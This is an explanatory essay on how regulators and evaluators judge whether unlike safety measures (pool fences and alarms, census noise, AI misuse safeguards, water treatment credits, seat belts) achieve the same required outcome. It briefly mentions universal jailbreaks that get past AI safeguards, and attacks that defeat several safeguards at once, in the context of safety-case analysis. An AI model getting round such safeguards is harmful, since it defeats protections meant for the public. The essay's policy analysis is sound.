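# Judging whether different safety measures achieve the same required outcome

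## Rules that set an outcome and leave the method open

Regulators can try to prevent a harm with a prescriptive rule, which specifies a method such as building a fence or fitting a filter, or with an outcome-based rule, which specifies the result and lets whoever has to comply choose the method. Legal scholars usually call these design standards and performance standards. Coglianese, Nash and Olmstead (2003), in *Performance-Based Regulation*, trace the distinction back to the Code of Hammurabi, which required builders to make the walls of a house solid but let them decide how.

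A rule to prevent small children from drowning in home pools could be prescriptive or outcome-based. The prescriptive version requires the owner to put up a fence at least 1.2 meters high, which an inspector can check with a tape measure. Under the outcome-based version, the owner must keep unsupervised children under five away from the water. One owner might build a fence, another buy an alarm, and a third hire a lifeguard. Somebody, such as a regulator, court or auditor, then has to decide whether these measures achieve the required result, and whether they achieve it equally well. A mitigation is any measure that someone takes to reduce a risk, such as the fence, alarm or lifeguard. When the risk comes from an AI system, a mitigation is also called a safeguard.

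Most real rules fall between the extremes. A railroad rule could require that trackside vegetation not become a fire hazard, or it could require that vegetation stay three feet from the track. Coglianese, Nash and Olmstead count both as performance standards, though the three-foot version leaves the railroad little to decide beyond how to cut. Other rules prescribe a design but include an "equivalency clause", which lets a firm use other means if it can show comparable performance. Under California's pool law, for example, a new or remodeled pool at a single-family home needs at least two safety features from a list, according to a city handout, *Swimming Pool Drowning Prevention Safety Features Measure* (2020). The last item, in the text of *Health and Safety Code section 115922* at Public.Law, is "other means of protection", provided an approved laboratory has verified that they protect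 at least as well as the listed features. So even a mostly prescriptive rule can require someone to judge whether different methods are equally good.

### The case for leaving the method open

The argument for these rules is largely about cost and change. A firm that knows its own plant can look for the cheapest way to reach the target, and it can adopt a better method later without waiting for regulators to rewrite the rule. Prescriptive rules tie everyone to the technology the drafters knew about. Coglianese, Nash and Olmstead, summarizing a 2002 workshop of regulators and researchers, also report the less familiar criticism that a prescriptive rule can be a "fig leaf", where everyone complies but nobody knows how much this improves safety.

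A dispute over an unfenced pool in rural Marlborough, New Zealand, went to the national building ministry, and the Ministry of Business, Innovation and Employment's *Determination 2020/026* (2020) sets out the arguments. The ten-by-four-meter pool was among extensive gardens and had a cover that closed over the water. The district council supported allowing covers. It argued that insisting on fences ignores newer pool safety systems, that position and landscaping make a fence difficult at some older properties, and that fencing a pool at those properties would be disproportionately expensive compared with fencing a new one.

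Some firms, especially small ones, would rather have the regulator tell them what to do than pay to work out their own method. Trade associations and governments write codes of practice to help them, but these codes sometimes become the kind of prescriptive rules that the outcome-based rule was supposed to replace.

The evidence that outcome-based rules work better is also thin. Coglianese, Nash and Olmstead found no systematic study comparing performance standards with other kinds of rule, though they searched the academic literature, asked the workshop's participants and put out a call on an international mailing list. Fourteen years later, in *The Limits of Performance-Based Regulation*, Coglianese (2017) still described the reasons for using performance standards as largely theoretical and conjectural.

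### The result has to be measurable

A regulator who gives up control of the method can check only the result. The main objection to outcome-based rules is therefore that they depend on someone being able to specify the result, measure it and keep monitoring it.

Checking whether a firm has achieved the required outcome is sometimes easy. If a smokestack has a continuous monitor, the regulator can read the pollution level directly, and it makes no difference whether the firm installed a scrubber or switched fuels. But regulators can't wait for a nuclear meltdown or a building fire to find out whether the precautions were good enough, so they have to predict performance, usually with models. Those models rest on assumptions about things like how people react to a fire alarm. One participant at the 2002 workshop worried about "legitimate self-delusion", in which firms interpret their own models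 and data too favorably.

Rules that set an outcome can fail even when regulators can measure it. Volkswagen evaded American limits on nitrogen oxides for seven years. Coglianese uses the case in The Regulatory Review's *On the Pitfalls of Performance Standards* (2017) to show how firms can abuse flexibility. Firms can also pass a test without cheating and still not achieve its purpose. The first American air bag standard relied on crash-test dummies the size of an average adult man, and air bags that met it created additional risk for children and smaller adults. Makers of medicine bottles met a child-resistance standard with caps that adults could not open easily, so adults left the bottles open.

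*What Volkswagen Reveals about the Limits of Performance-Based Regulation* concludes that rules that set an outcome can work, but only when regulators can be sure of how firms actually perform. Where the risk is high and engineers already know that an existing technology works well, the 2003 article suggests that prescribing the technology may be the better choice. In *Management-Based Regulation*, Coglianese and Lazer describe a third option, which is to require a firm to plan for the public goal without fixing either the method or a measured result. This helps when the result is hard to observe, but to judge the plan, a regulator still has to form a view about what it will achieve.

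### When the methods differ in kind

Drownings are more like meltdowns than smokestack emissions because they are rare. Counting them at any one pool provides almost no evidence about how well that pool's fence or alarm works. The evaluator therefore has to reason from how each measure is meant to prevent drowning, which makes the differences between a fence and an alarm very important.

The measures differ in how they fail. The Marlborough owner proposed the cover alone or, if that was not enough, the cover with one of two alarms. The ministry accepted that a closed cover has the same effect as a fence, but was concerned about an open one. An adult can forget to close a cover, whereas a self-closing gate shuts on its own. The council replied that people also prop gates open. They do, but that takes effort, unlike forgetting to close a cover. The alarms were meant to protect against a cover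 left open, but one starts to watch for movement only after the water has been still for ten minutes, and the manual for the other advises waiting 10 to 30 minutes after a swim before putting it back in the pool. When they work by detecting movement in the water, both alarms also sound only once the child is already in it.

The ministry ruled that neither the cover alone nor the cover with an alarm complied, largely because the law required restricting access to the pool. An alarm that goes off after a child falls in does not restrict access, even if it brings a parent in time. The owner would have had a better argument under a rule that no child may drown, though perhaps not a winning one, because drowning happens so fast. The ministry also noted that public pools may rely heavily on supervision because other requirements apply there. Whether a safety measure is acceptable can therefore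 depend on which other requirements apply to the pool.

Mitigations also protect different people. According to AQUA Magazine's *Cracking the Pool Barrier Code*, nearly 70 percent of childhood drownings happen when nobody is supposed to be swimming. A fence can prevent some of those deaths, but a lifeguard who is on duty only during swims cannot. However, a latch that stops a three-year-old does not protect a nine-year-old who can open the gate and cannot swim well, and a lifeguard might save that child. Even if the two measures prevented the same number of deaths, they would not be substitutes, because they would save different children. A rule that covers only children under five leaves the nine-year-old out of the comparison, which makes the evaluator's job easier but may or may not be what the legislature wanted.

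The measures also produce different kinds of evidence. An inspector can measure a fence and try its latch. For the first of the two alarms, the manual recommends testing it by dropping a nine-liter container into the pool from a height of 200 millimeters. That test is informative about a child who falls in but much less so about one who walks down the steps, and the American standard for pool alarms requires a warning that some devices may not detect gradual entry. For a lifeguard, the evidence is a training certificate and a duty roster, and it is not obvious how to compare a duty roster with a latch test. California's laboratory requirement does not solve this problem, because the laboratory verifies the new device against standards for the features already on the list. That works for a better alarm, but it is less clear what the laboratory should do with a device unlike anything on the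 list.

The Marlborough council tried to avoid these difficulties by citing the record. A higher proportion of other barriers than of covers had failed inspection, often because gates were not working, and there was no report of a young child drowning at a pool with only a cover. The ministry answered that the failed inspections showed poor maintenance, which owners can fix, and were no evidence that covers complied. The absence of drownings is weak evidence too. The owner put the number of covered pools in the district at a little over 200 and deaths in home pools at about five a year nationwide, so 200 pools could easily go many years without a death, whatever barriers they had.

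### Census answers and AI misuse

The US census is the first of two cases in which the required outcome is hard to measure. The law, reproduced on the Census Bureau's *Title 13* page, forbids publications from which someone could identify an individual's data, but it names no technique for preventing that. According to Desfontaines, in *Banning noise will be a disaster for statistical data products*, the Bureau relied mainly on swapping from 1990 to 2010, exchanging details between records before making the tables. For 2020 it moved to adding random noise under a mathematical guarantee called differential privacy. In June 2026 its parent department issued an order, the Department of Commerce's *Disclosure Avoidance for Statistical Products* (2026), that bans noise altogether. The order makes coarser categories the preferred method and withholding figures a last resort. The Census Bureau's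 *Understanding the New Disclosure Avoidance Policy* (2026) counts swapping as noise, so swapping is banned too. The Bureau must now follow a rule about methods while still meeting the law's outcome-based duty of confidentiality. Supporters of the order consider the permitted methods more transparent and easier to understand, as Brookings' *What's the noise?* reports. Dwork and other computer scientists, in *An American privacy emergency* (2026), expect less useful statistics, weaker protection, or both. Deciding between these views requires comparing how well coarser tables and noise protect individuals' data.

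The second case is the misuse of AI systems, where a person deliberately uses a system to cause harm. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) describes the mitigations Google DeepMind is considering. Developers can train a model to refuse harmful requests, monitor its use for signs of an attack, restrict it to vetted customers, and secure it against theft. A developer may then offer a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is safe enough for a stated use. Vetting customers and training a model to refuse work very differently, and the harms are too severe for anyone to wait and observe them. Testers who attack the safeguards can measure how difficult it is to reach a dangerous capability, but Shah and colleagues say that relating that difficulty to overall risk needs more research.

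### The order of the evaluator's work

The evaluator must first state the outcome precisely enough to test. In Marlborough, much depended on whether the aim was to restrict access or to prevent drowning. The evaluator then chooses a yardstick, a unit for comparing the effects of different mitigations. For pools, it might be expected drownings per 10,000 pools per year. The evaluator also needs a baseline to measure each effect against, and the choice of baseline can reverse the verdict. A cover and an alarm look like a clear improvement over an open pool. But when the ministry considered whether to waive the rule, it compared them with a fence and a self-closing gate, and was not satisfied that the danger to small children would stay about the same.

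Once the outcome, metric and baseline are fixed, the evaluator can measure each mitigation using whatever evidence it produces. The results will almost never be identical, so the last step is to decide whether the difference is small enough to ignore.

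## Stating the outcome so that it can be tested

An outcome is precise enough to test once it specifies the harm to prevent, the people to protect, the adversary or operating conditions, the baseline, and the threshold with its time period. Most rules leave at least one of these open, so two honest evaluators can fill the gap differently and reach opposite verdicts from the same evidence.

### How a gap can reverse the verdict

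In the Marlborough pool dispute, the required outcome did not specify whether the harm was drowning or access to the water. A confidentiality requirement can be unclear in a similar way. Suppose a published census table shows that all eight households on a block rent their homes. Anyone who knows a family on that block can now tell that they rent, even though nobody has matched a name to a census record. An evaluator who thinks the harm is matching names to records will pass the table, while one who thinks the harm is learning something new about a named person will fail it.

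The choice of whom to protect matters when a measure spreads risk unevenly. Suppose there are two ways to publish statistics about a town of 10,000 people. An even method gives everybody a 1 percent chance of exposure, so about 100 people lose their privacy. An uneven method poses no risk to 9,950 people but is certain to expose the other 50, who have unusual characteristics. The uneven method halves the average risk but raises the highest risk to any one person from 1 percent to 100 percent.

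Rules can describe an adversary precisely. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), a voluntary code for developers of the most advanced AI models, defines non-state outside attackers as roughly comparable to ten experienced cybersecurity professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million on one operation, with major attack infrastructure but no existing access to the target. Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025), in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, plan instead for a novice with little relevant experience and less than $30,000. Suppose that a filter on harmful requests delays a novice by six weeks and a professional team by one day, while identity checks delay both by two weeks. If the rule mentions only "misuse", an evaluator who assumes novices can correctly judge the filter better, while one who assumes professionals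 can correctly judge the identity checks better.

The baseline can change even within one document. Clymer and colleagues word their main claim in two ways, saying that an AI assistant "does not pose risk above a certain level" and that it "does not increase risks" above a threshold. Suppose the threshold is 100 expected deaths a year, attackers would cause 80 without any AI, and the assistant adds 50. An evaluator who compares the total of 130 with the threshold would reject the assistant, while one who compares only the added 50 would approve it. The paper's equations show that the increase is meant, because they subtract the risk that would exist without the assistant.

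A threshold needs a time period because the chance of harm grows over time. The US government keeps individual census answers confidential for 72 years. If census tables carry a 1 percent chance of exposing those answers each year, and the years are independent, the chance over 72 years is slightly more than 50 percent. The tables would therefore meet a 5 percent limit over one year but not over the full period.

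The evaluator should fill in all five items before measuring anything, because someone who already knows that the filter stops novices will be tempted to define the adversary as a novice.

### Who has to prove equivalence

Laws that allow alternative methods differ in who must show that the alternative is good enough, whom they must convince, and what evidence they need.

Trade law on food safety has one of the more complete arrangements for judging equivalence. Under Article 4 of the World Trade Organization's agreement on sanitary measures, an importing country must accept another country's different measures if the exporting country "objectively demonstrates" that they achieve the importer's own level of protection. The importer judges the evidence, and the exporter must give it reasonable access for inspections and tests. But an exporter cannot show that it meets a level of protection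 nobody has stated, and an importer that wanted to shield its farmers could keep finding the evidence insufficient. The Codex Alimentarius Commission, the international food standards body, addressed this in its 2003 guidelines on equivalence, which call on the importing country to explain what its measure is for, which risk it covers, and on what objective basis it will compare the two measures.

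American aircraft certification uses a narrower comparison. The Federal Aviation Administration can approve a design that breaks one of its airworthiness rules if other factors compensate and provide "an equivalent level of safety". The manufacturer proposes those factors and supplies the supporting analysis or tests, and the agency decides whether the design is equivalent. The baseline is clearly an aircraft that follows the rule in question, but the threshold for equivalence is often unclear. For example, the agency has accepted exit signs with a green running figure in place of the red lettering its rules describe, but the lettering rule doesn't specify how quickly passengers should find the door. Someone has to work out how well the old sign performed before judging whether the new one matches it.

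The AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI, is less specific about how to show equivalence. If European standards bodies fail to produce a suitable technical standard, the European Commission may write "common specifications", and developers who follow them are presumed to comply with the Act. Under paragraph 5 of Article 41, published on the European Commission's *Article 41* page, a developer who departs from the specifications must "duly justify" that its own solutions meet the Act's requirements "to a level at least equivalent thereto". The developer therefore has to show equivalence, but the paragraph doesn't specify to whom or with what evidence.

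The paragraph also mixes comparison with the Act's requirement and comparison with the specification. Suppose the Act requires an appropriate level of accuracy, 97 percent would be appropriate, and the specification sets the minimum at 99. A system with 98 percent accuracy meets the requirement but not the specification. "Thereto" seems to refer to the specifications, in which case the system fails, and a specification meant as one optional way to comply would set the minimum for every other way.

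Articles 53(4) and 55(2) cover general-purpose AI models, such as those behind chatbots. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces the current wording. A developer who follows neither an approved code of practice nor a European standard must demonstrate "alternative adequate means of compliance for assessment by the Commission". The Commission therefore decides what is adequate, but the required level is unclear. "Adequate" refers back to the underlying duty, which for the riskiest models is to "assess and mitigate possible systemic risks". That duty has no stated adversary, baseline or threshold. A developer could argue that its safeguards are adequate because they greatly reduce the risk from an unprotected model, and the Commission could answer that a rival following the code reduces it further. Article 55 also requires developers to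 test their models adversarially and document the results, so there will be at least some evidence to argue about.

### What changed in 2026

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* amended the AI Act in July 2026. It left Articles 41, 53 and 55 unchanged but changed some related provisions. It postponed the requirements for high-risk AI systems to December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the type of system, so Article 41(5) has little application to those systems yet. It also removed the Commission's power to formally approve a code of practice and give it general validity. Its introductory notes say that codes have "limited legal effect" and create no presumption of compliance. Articles 53(4) and 55(2) still refer to an "approved" code, which presumably now means one that the Commission has assessed as adequate.

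The amendments add their own equivalence test for AI systems that are part of products already covered by other safety laws. A new Article 2(13) allows limits on the AI Act's requirements for these systems where the product law provides "an equivalent or higher level of protection" and the overall level of protection does not fall. The Commission has until August 2, 2027 to specify the cases. It compares the two laws itself, and developers do not have to prove equivalence.

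Another addition bans AI systems that generate sexual images of identifiable people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material. According to Abreu Advogados' *Digital Omnibus Regulation on AI* (2026), the ban applies from December 2, 2026. If a system is not intended to produce such material but foreseeably could, it is banned unless it has "reasonable and adequate" safeguards. The European Union's notes list very different safeguards, including cleaning the training data, training the model to refuse, filtering content and restricting use. They count as adequate if they match the state of the art and "demonstrably prevent or sufficiently reduce" the likelihood of such material. This test specifies the harm and, to some extent, the adversary, who misuses the system in foreseeable ways without significant technical modification, but its only threshold for how far the likelihood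 must fall is the word "sufficiently".

### When the regulated party judges itself

The EU code of practice lets developers judge, largely on their own, whether a new model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. Under the European Commission's text, the developer need not publish a summary of its risk report for such a model. The developer can also skip independent outside evaluation, according to Kris Yotam's wiki's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. Appendix 2.2 of the code sets the conditions. The developer must foresee no materially different way for the new model to cause harm. The new model must score at most negligibly higher than the reference model on relevant benchmarks. There must also be no known difference, such as in architecture or safeguards, that would foreseeably raise the risk.

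Benchmarks of this kind can support the view that the new model is no more capable than the old one, but they can't show that its safeguards work as well. The condition about known differences covers safeguards, but a developer that has tested its safeguards less will know of fewer differences. The main check is that developers must keep detailed descriptions of their evaluations and safeguards and, on request, give them to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models.

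The code's preamble, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, also encourages new methods. It states that these merit consideration for wider use if developers can demonstrate that they achieve "equal or superior safety or security outcomes" more efficiently. The preamble does not explain how to compare the outcomes.

The US census statute, as reproduced in PolicyRisk's *Title 13, §9*, forbids officials to publish anything from which "the data furnished by any particular establishment or individual" can be identified. It does not require anyone to prove compliance before publication. The Census Bureau itself decides whether its tables comply, and its judgment stands unless the Commerce Department overrules it, as happened in June 2026, or somebody sues.

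### Two outcomes with the gaps filled

The table lists the five items for both main cases. The census column uses one possible reading of the statute and an invented threshold. The AI column follows Clymer and colleagues.

| | Census confidentiality | Misuse of an AI assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Harm | Someone uses published statistics to learn a respondent's answers | Large-scale harm by one specified route, counted for example in expected deaths |
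| Who is protected | Every respondent, including the most exposed | The public as a whole |
| Adversary | Someone with commercial data files, ample computing power and all the published tables | A novice with less than $30,000 who spends more than two weeks on an attempt |
| Baseline | What that person could infer without the respondent's answers | The same world without the AI assistant |
| Threshold and period | No respondent's chance of exposure rises by more than one percentage point over 72 years | Added risk stays below a set number per year, with one month to correct problems |

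The statute fills in only part of the census column. Its phrase "any particular" individual is hard to reconcile with a method that protects people well on average but exposes a few. The law also protects businesses. It mentions individuals but not households, which matters for methods that protect one person's record at a time.

The evaluator still has to specify the attacker, the baseline and the threshold. A data broker with files on millions of people is a different attacker from a former spouse who already knows almost everything about one household. Experts also disagree about the right baseline for attacks on census tables. Read literally, "can be identified" seems to allow no risk. But almost any useful table slightly narrows down somebody's possible answers, so a workable test needs a threshold above zero, and Congress did not provide one.

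The outcome in the AI column is total expected deaths across the whole population, so a safeguard that shifts the danger from one city to another leaves the result unchanged. Under a rule worded like the census law, though, the people of the second city would have grounds for complaint.

### From a risk level to a number

AI developers usually describe unacceptable risk in words. In 2025, for example, OpenAI had a "high" risk threshold, and Anthropic had a set of safeguards called ASL-3 for models above a certain level of capability. Nobody can check whether a measured risk is below a threshold that is defined only in words, so Clymer and colleagues begin their safety case by converting the developer's risk levels into quantities, which gives them a threshold they call T.

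They do not recommend a value for T. Their aim is for a dangerous model with safeguards to pose about as much risk as a less capable model that has no safeguards and falls within a lower risk level. This suggests that the developer can set T by estimating how much harm a model at the very top of the acceptable level would add without safeguards.

Suppose that experts expect five serious attempts a year, that each successful attempt would kill 10,000 people, and that this borderline model would raise an attacker's chance of success from 1 percent to 1.2 percent. The added harm is 5 × 0.002 × 10,000, so T is 100 expected deaths a year. A more capable model passes if its safeguards keep the added risk below T. The full calculation of added risk, known as uplift, also accounts for how long attackers are willing to keep trying.

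These numbers are rough estimates. If another developer's experts think the borderline model would raise the chance of success to 1.5 percent, T becomes 250. Safeguards that leave 180 expected deaths a year would then pass at one company and fail at the other, though both use the same word for the level they consider acceptable. Clymer and colleagues describe their calculation as a toy model with highly uncertain parameters, and argue that an uncertain model is generally more helpful than none.

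Some of the uncertainty cancels out, but only if the developer derives T from a borderline model and recalculates it when the estimates change. If there are really ten attempts a year instead of five, the borderline model and the safeguarded model both become twice as dangerous, so the comparison between them stays the same. If a government instead fixes T at 100 deaths a year, an error in the number of attempts changes the safeguarded model's estimated harm but not T, so it can change the verdict.

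An expected value also doesn't distinguish steady losses from rare catastrophes, though the original wording may have. One hundred expected deaths a year could mean about 100 deaths every year, or a 1 percent chance each year of 10,000 deaths. A developer that defined "high" risk in terms of catastrophes may care much more about the second case, and would need a separate limit on the probability of a very large event.

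The evaluator must also decide which estimate has to be below T. If T is 100, a model passes on a best estimate of 60 but fails on a cautious upper estimate of 140. Clymer and colleagues require the cautious estimate, but they warn that overly conservative evaluations can end up "crying wolf" and burdening companies for no reason.

The time period needs similar care because safeguards can fail after release. In the paper's example, the developer forecasts the risk one month ahead and has that month to fix the safeguards or restrict access. The authors call the month arbitrary and test it with a simulation in which a universal jailbreak, a trick that gets past the safeguards on any question, suddenly appears. With their example settings, the risk takes three months to exceed T, so a one-month response is fast enough. If the jailbreak allowed someone to cause large-scale harm within days, a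 month would be too slow, even if the annual risk had been low before.

European regulators require less than this. Under the code of practice, as the Future of Life Institute reproduces it, each developer describes and justifies its own criteria for acceptable risk, and may define them as tiers without attaching a number. Two developers can therefore each send the AI Office a well-argued framework and judge their remaining risk acceptable, leaving the office no way to tell whether they accept the same amount of risk.

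## Units that put unlike measures on one scale

A threshold helps to compare methods only if the evaluator can express what each method achieves in the same unit. American drinking water regulators use one unit to compare filters, ultraviolet lamps, ozone and even agreements with upstream farmers. It works well enough to show what a good common unit needs.

The rules concern Cryptosporidium, a parasite that causes diarrhea. In 1993 it got into Milwaukee's water supply, made an estimated 403,000 people ill and killed at least 50. It spreads as oocysts, tiny thick-walled capsules that sometimes pass through filters and that chlorine barely harms. In the Federal Register's *National Primary Drinking Water Regulations* (2006), the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) says it wanted treated water to contain fewer than one infectious oocyst per 10,000 liters. No approved laboratory method can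 routinely measure that few, so the agency requires each plant to reduce the number of oocysts by a set factor, which it counts in logs.

One log is a tenfold reduction, so half a log eliminates about 68 percent of the oocysts, 1 log 90 percent, 2 logs 99 percent and 3 logs 99.9 percent. A treatment that lowers the concentration from C₁ to C₂ achieves log₁₀(C₁) − log₁₀(C₂) logs. When one treatment follows another, the fractions that survive each one multiply, so the logs add. Suppose a filter lets through one oocyst in 1,000, and ultraviolet light then leaves one in ten of those able to infect anyone. Together they leave one in 10,000 still infectious, which is 3 logs plus 1 log, or 4 logs. The logs can be added even though the filter removes oocysts while the light disables them and leaves them in the water.

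### How a plant earns its credits

Each treatment receives "log credits" toward a required total, but the evidence behind the credits varies a lot. The current conditions are in *Microbial toolbox options for meeting Cryptosporidium treatment requirements* in the eCFR, the federal government's online code of regulations.

Most plants that treat river or lake water use conventional filtration. Chemicals make the particles clump together, the clumps settle in a basin, and the water then passes through a filter. EPA gives 3 logs of credit to any such plant that complies with its older rules, because the studies it reviewed suggested these plants typically remove about that much. A plant without a settling basin gets 2.5 logs, since basins removed at least half a log in the studies.

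For ultraviolet light and ozone, the plant has to measure a dose. It gets credit for 3 logs with an ultraviolet dose of 12 millijoules per square centimeter. For ozone, the dose is the concentration multiplied by the minutes of contact. At 10°C, 1 log requires 9.9 milligram-minutes per liter, such as 1 milligram per liter for about ten minutes. Near freezing, 1 log requires 24 milligram-minutes per liter, because ozone works more slowly in cold water.

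A regulator can allow for weak evidence by reducing the credit it gives a treatment, as with bag filters. Testers push particles through sample filters and measure how many come out. The rule then subtracts 1 log from the result, because individual filters vary and nobody can test an installed bag filter directly for leaks. A bag filter that removes 3 logs in the test therefore gets a credit of 2 logs. The deduction doesn't apply to membrane filters because operators can test them for leaks, normally once a day, but their credit can't exceed the removal that the leak test can verify.

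A plant can also earn half a log with a watershed control program, which is meant to keep oocysts out of the source water, for example by working with livestock farmers or replacing failing septic systems. The plant needs a state-approved plan, a yearly report and regular surveys of the area. Nobody has to show that oocysts fell by 68 percent, the reduction that half a log represents. EPA acknowledges in the Federal Register that the effect depends on the site, and it took the half-log figure from an advisory committee. If the state never replies to a plan that meets the other requirements, the plant gets the credit anyway. Half a log from a watershed program counts the same in the total as half a log from ozone, though the evidence for the ozone is far better.

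### One plant's sum

The required total depends on how contaminated the source water is. Under the eCFR's *Bin classification for filtered systems*, a plant whose source water averages less than 0.075 oocysts per liter needs no extra treatment. The total is 4 logs from 0.075 up to 1 oocyst per liter, 5 logs from 1 to 3, and 5.5 logs above that.

Take a conventional plant on a river that averages 2 oocysts per liter. It needs 5 logs and already has 3, and it could find the other 2 like this:

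| Measure | Credit | What the plant has to show |
|---|---|---|
| Conventional filtration | 3.0 | It complies with the older filtration rules |
| Very clear filtered water | 0.5 | Cloudiness stays within a strict limit in 95 percent of each month's measurements |
| Watershed control program | 0.5 | It carries out a state-approved plan |
| Ozone at 10°C | 1.0 | A daily calculation gives at least 9.9 milligram-minutes per liter |
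| Total | 5.0 | |

The plant could instead skip the last three measures and install ultraviolet lamps that deliver 5.8 millijoules per square centimeter, which earn 2 logs on their own. Either way, the water should end up with 2 oocysts per 100,000 liters, or 0.2 per 10,000 liters, which is well within EPA's target. These figures are approximate because the rule doesn't correct for oocysts that laboratories miss or for counted oocysts that can't infect anyone. In an EPA trial, laboratories found on average just 43 percent of the oocysts that researchers had added to the samples.

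EPA calculates a person's daily risk of infection by multiplying four numbers: the oocysts per liter of source water, the fraction that survives treatment, the liters the person drinks, and the chance that one oocyst causes an infection. The last number is based on studies that gave volunteers known doses. The lowest dose was ten oocysts, so EPA used statistical models to estimate the effect of one, and the estimates ranged from 4 to 16 percent. For the river plant, this works out to roughly 3 to 12 infections a year per 10,000 customers, if every oocyst is infectious.

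That fourfold uncertainty affects how many logs EPA should require, but not whether ozone and ultraviolet light are equivalent, because people who drink the water swallow the same number of live oocysts with either treatment. The log unit is useful partly because evaluators can use it to compare treatments without determining how dangerous the parasite is.

### What makes the sum valid

Log credits work because they refer to a single named hazard. The ultraviolet dose table in the eCFR has a separate column for viruses. A plant needs 12 millijoules for 3 logs against Cryptosporidium. Against viruses, it needs 39 for half a log and 143 for 3 logs. Chlorine, by contrast, kills viruses easily and does little to Cryptosporidium. An evaluator comparing ultraviolet light with chlorine could therefore rank either one first, depending on the organism.

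The credits also depend on measurements of how much each dose achieves, and on a test organism that behaves like the real one. Operators can't learn much by looking for surviving parasites in a running plant, because there are too few to count. To validate an ultraviolet reactor, testers run it at full scale with a microbe whose response to the light they already know. For filters, they can use Cryptosporidium or a substitute, such as plastic beads, that the filter removes "no more efficiently" than the parasite itself. The rule lets a test understate a filter's performance but not overstate it, as it would if the beads were bigger than the parasite's oocysts and the filter caught more of them.

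Adding the credits must also be legitimate. It assumes that the second treatment removes the same share of what reaches it as it would have removed from untreated water. This is plausible for a filter followed by ultraviolet light, because the two work in unrelated ways. It is much less plausible for two bag filters in a row, because an oocyst small enough to slip past one may well slip past the other. Similarly, a trick that defeats one AI safeguard may also defeat the next. Two bag filters worth 2 logs each would add up to 4 logs, but EPA allows at most 2.5, and only if the two have been tested together. The rule also prevents double counting. If a plant proves the performance of a whole series of treatments in its own study, it can't also claim the standard credit for one of them.

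A total can also hide how often a treatment fails. Suppose an ultraviolet reactor achieves 3 logs for 99 percent of the water but is off for the other 1 percent. About 1.1 percent of all the oocysts survive, nearly all of them in the untreated water. That is over ten times as many as if the reactor had run continuously, and it reduces the average to slightly below 2 logs. EPA therefore requires reactors to work within their tested conditions for at least 95 percent of the water each month, although water outside those conditions may still get some treatment. Plants that don't filter must use two disinfectants, so that people have some protection when one breaks down. Some plants objected that this went beyond what the advisory committee had agreed and that EPA had provided no risk analysis to justify it. EPA answered that the second disinfectant was worth requiring because it provides a backup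 and protects against more kinds of microbe.

### Five logs for juice

American juice makers follow a similar rule with a fixed total. Under the eCFR's *Process controls*, they must achieve a 5-log reduction in the "pertinent microorganism", the most resistant dangerous microbe likely to occur in that juice. The FDA gives the bacterium *E. coli* O157:H7 as an example. The reduction must last for at least the juice's shelf life.

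Testing a treatment against the most resistant microbe covers several hazards at once, because a treatment that kills 99.999 percent of that microbe (a 5-log reduction) should kill at least that share of the others. However, the microbe most resistant to heat may not be the most resistant to ultraviolet light. Two juice makers could therefore both prove a 5-log reduction for different microbes, and an evaluator should check that each chose the right one for its treatment.

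The rule also shows how a regulator can adjust for weaker evidence without changing the total. Juice makers must normally treat the juice itself. Citrus processors may treat the surface of the fruit instead, presumably because microbes are unlikely to be inside an undamaged orange. Those that do must use clean, undamaged fruit picked from the tree and regularly test their juice for ordinary E. coli. The tests might reveal microbes that were inside the fruit.

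Unlike the water rule, the juice rule requires 5 logs no matter how contaminated the fruit was. Five logs would leave 10 bacteria from a million but 1,000 from a hundred million, so juice makers with equal credits don't necessarily sell equally safe juice.

Privacy researchers could use epsilon, the number that sets the strength of a differential privacy guarantee, as a similar shared unit. AI developers could use the time or resources a person needs to get past a safeguard. Some shared units have left out something important, and it helps to look at those before relying on either of these.

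### Seat belts that people could unhook

So few Americans wore seat belts in the late 1960s that the Department of Transportation decided to require "passive restraints", which protect people in the front seats automatically. Its 1977 standard let car makers choose between airbags and automatic belts, which attach to the door and need no buckling. White (1983) recounts this history in the Supreme Court's majority opinion in *Motor Vehicle Mfrs. Ass'n v. State Farm*. The department had added belts as an option because it believed they protected people as well as airbags did. At first, it had approved only a belt that could not be detached. Later, at a manufacturer's request, it also approved detachable belts after receiving assurances that they would be just as safe.

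The department had expected airbags in 60 percent of new cars. By 1981 manufacturers were planning automatic belts for about 99 percent, and most of these belts would be easy to detach and leave off. The department's road safety agency decided it could not reliably predict a rise in belt use of even 5 percentage points, and cancelled the whole requirement.

Treating the two devices as equal was a mistake because it assumed that people would wear the belt. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a belt prevents half of deaths when worn and an airbag, which requires no action, prevents 30 percent. The belt is better if everybody wears it, the two are equal at 60 percent use, and the airbag is better below that. A crash test with the belt fastened can't show how many people will wear it on the road. The same problem would arise if an ultraviolet reactor received its credit without a check that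 it was switched on.

All nine justices agreed that the agency should have considered requiring airbags alone. If one way of complying doesn't work, the obvious remedy is to stop accepting it, which the agency had not discussed. The justices split five to four over the automatic belts. Drivers with automatic belts had used them more than twice as often as drivers with ordinary belts, but they had chosen those cars, and the cars wouldn't start unless the belts were fastened. White accepted that the agency could discount this evidence, but he said it had overlooked inertia. An automatic belt, once reattached, keeps working until somebody unhooks it, while an ordinary belt has to be buckled each time, so people who sometimes wore belts might end up wearing them much more often. Justice Rehnquist and three others thought the agency had adequately explained why it expected only a small increase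 in belt use.

The Transportation Department reinstated the requirement in 1984 and again accepted airbags, detachable belts and nondetachable belts. According to the Justice Department's *Brief for the Federal Respondents in Opposition*, filed in a later challenge by New York, the Transportation Department did not regard airbags as simply better, because they cost $320 more per car, gave no protection in rollovers, and posed particular problems for small children. But while the rule was being phased in, a manufacturer could count each car with an airbag or another non-belt device as one and a half cars toward its quota. The Justice Department describes this bonus as an incentive to improve the technology, not as an estimate of how much safer those cars were.

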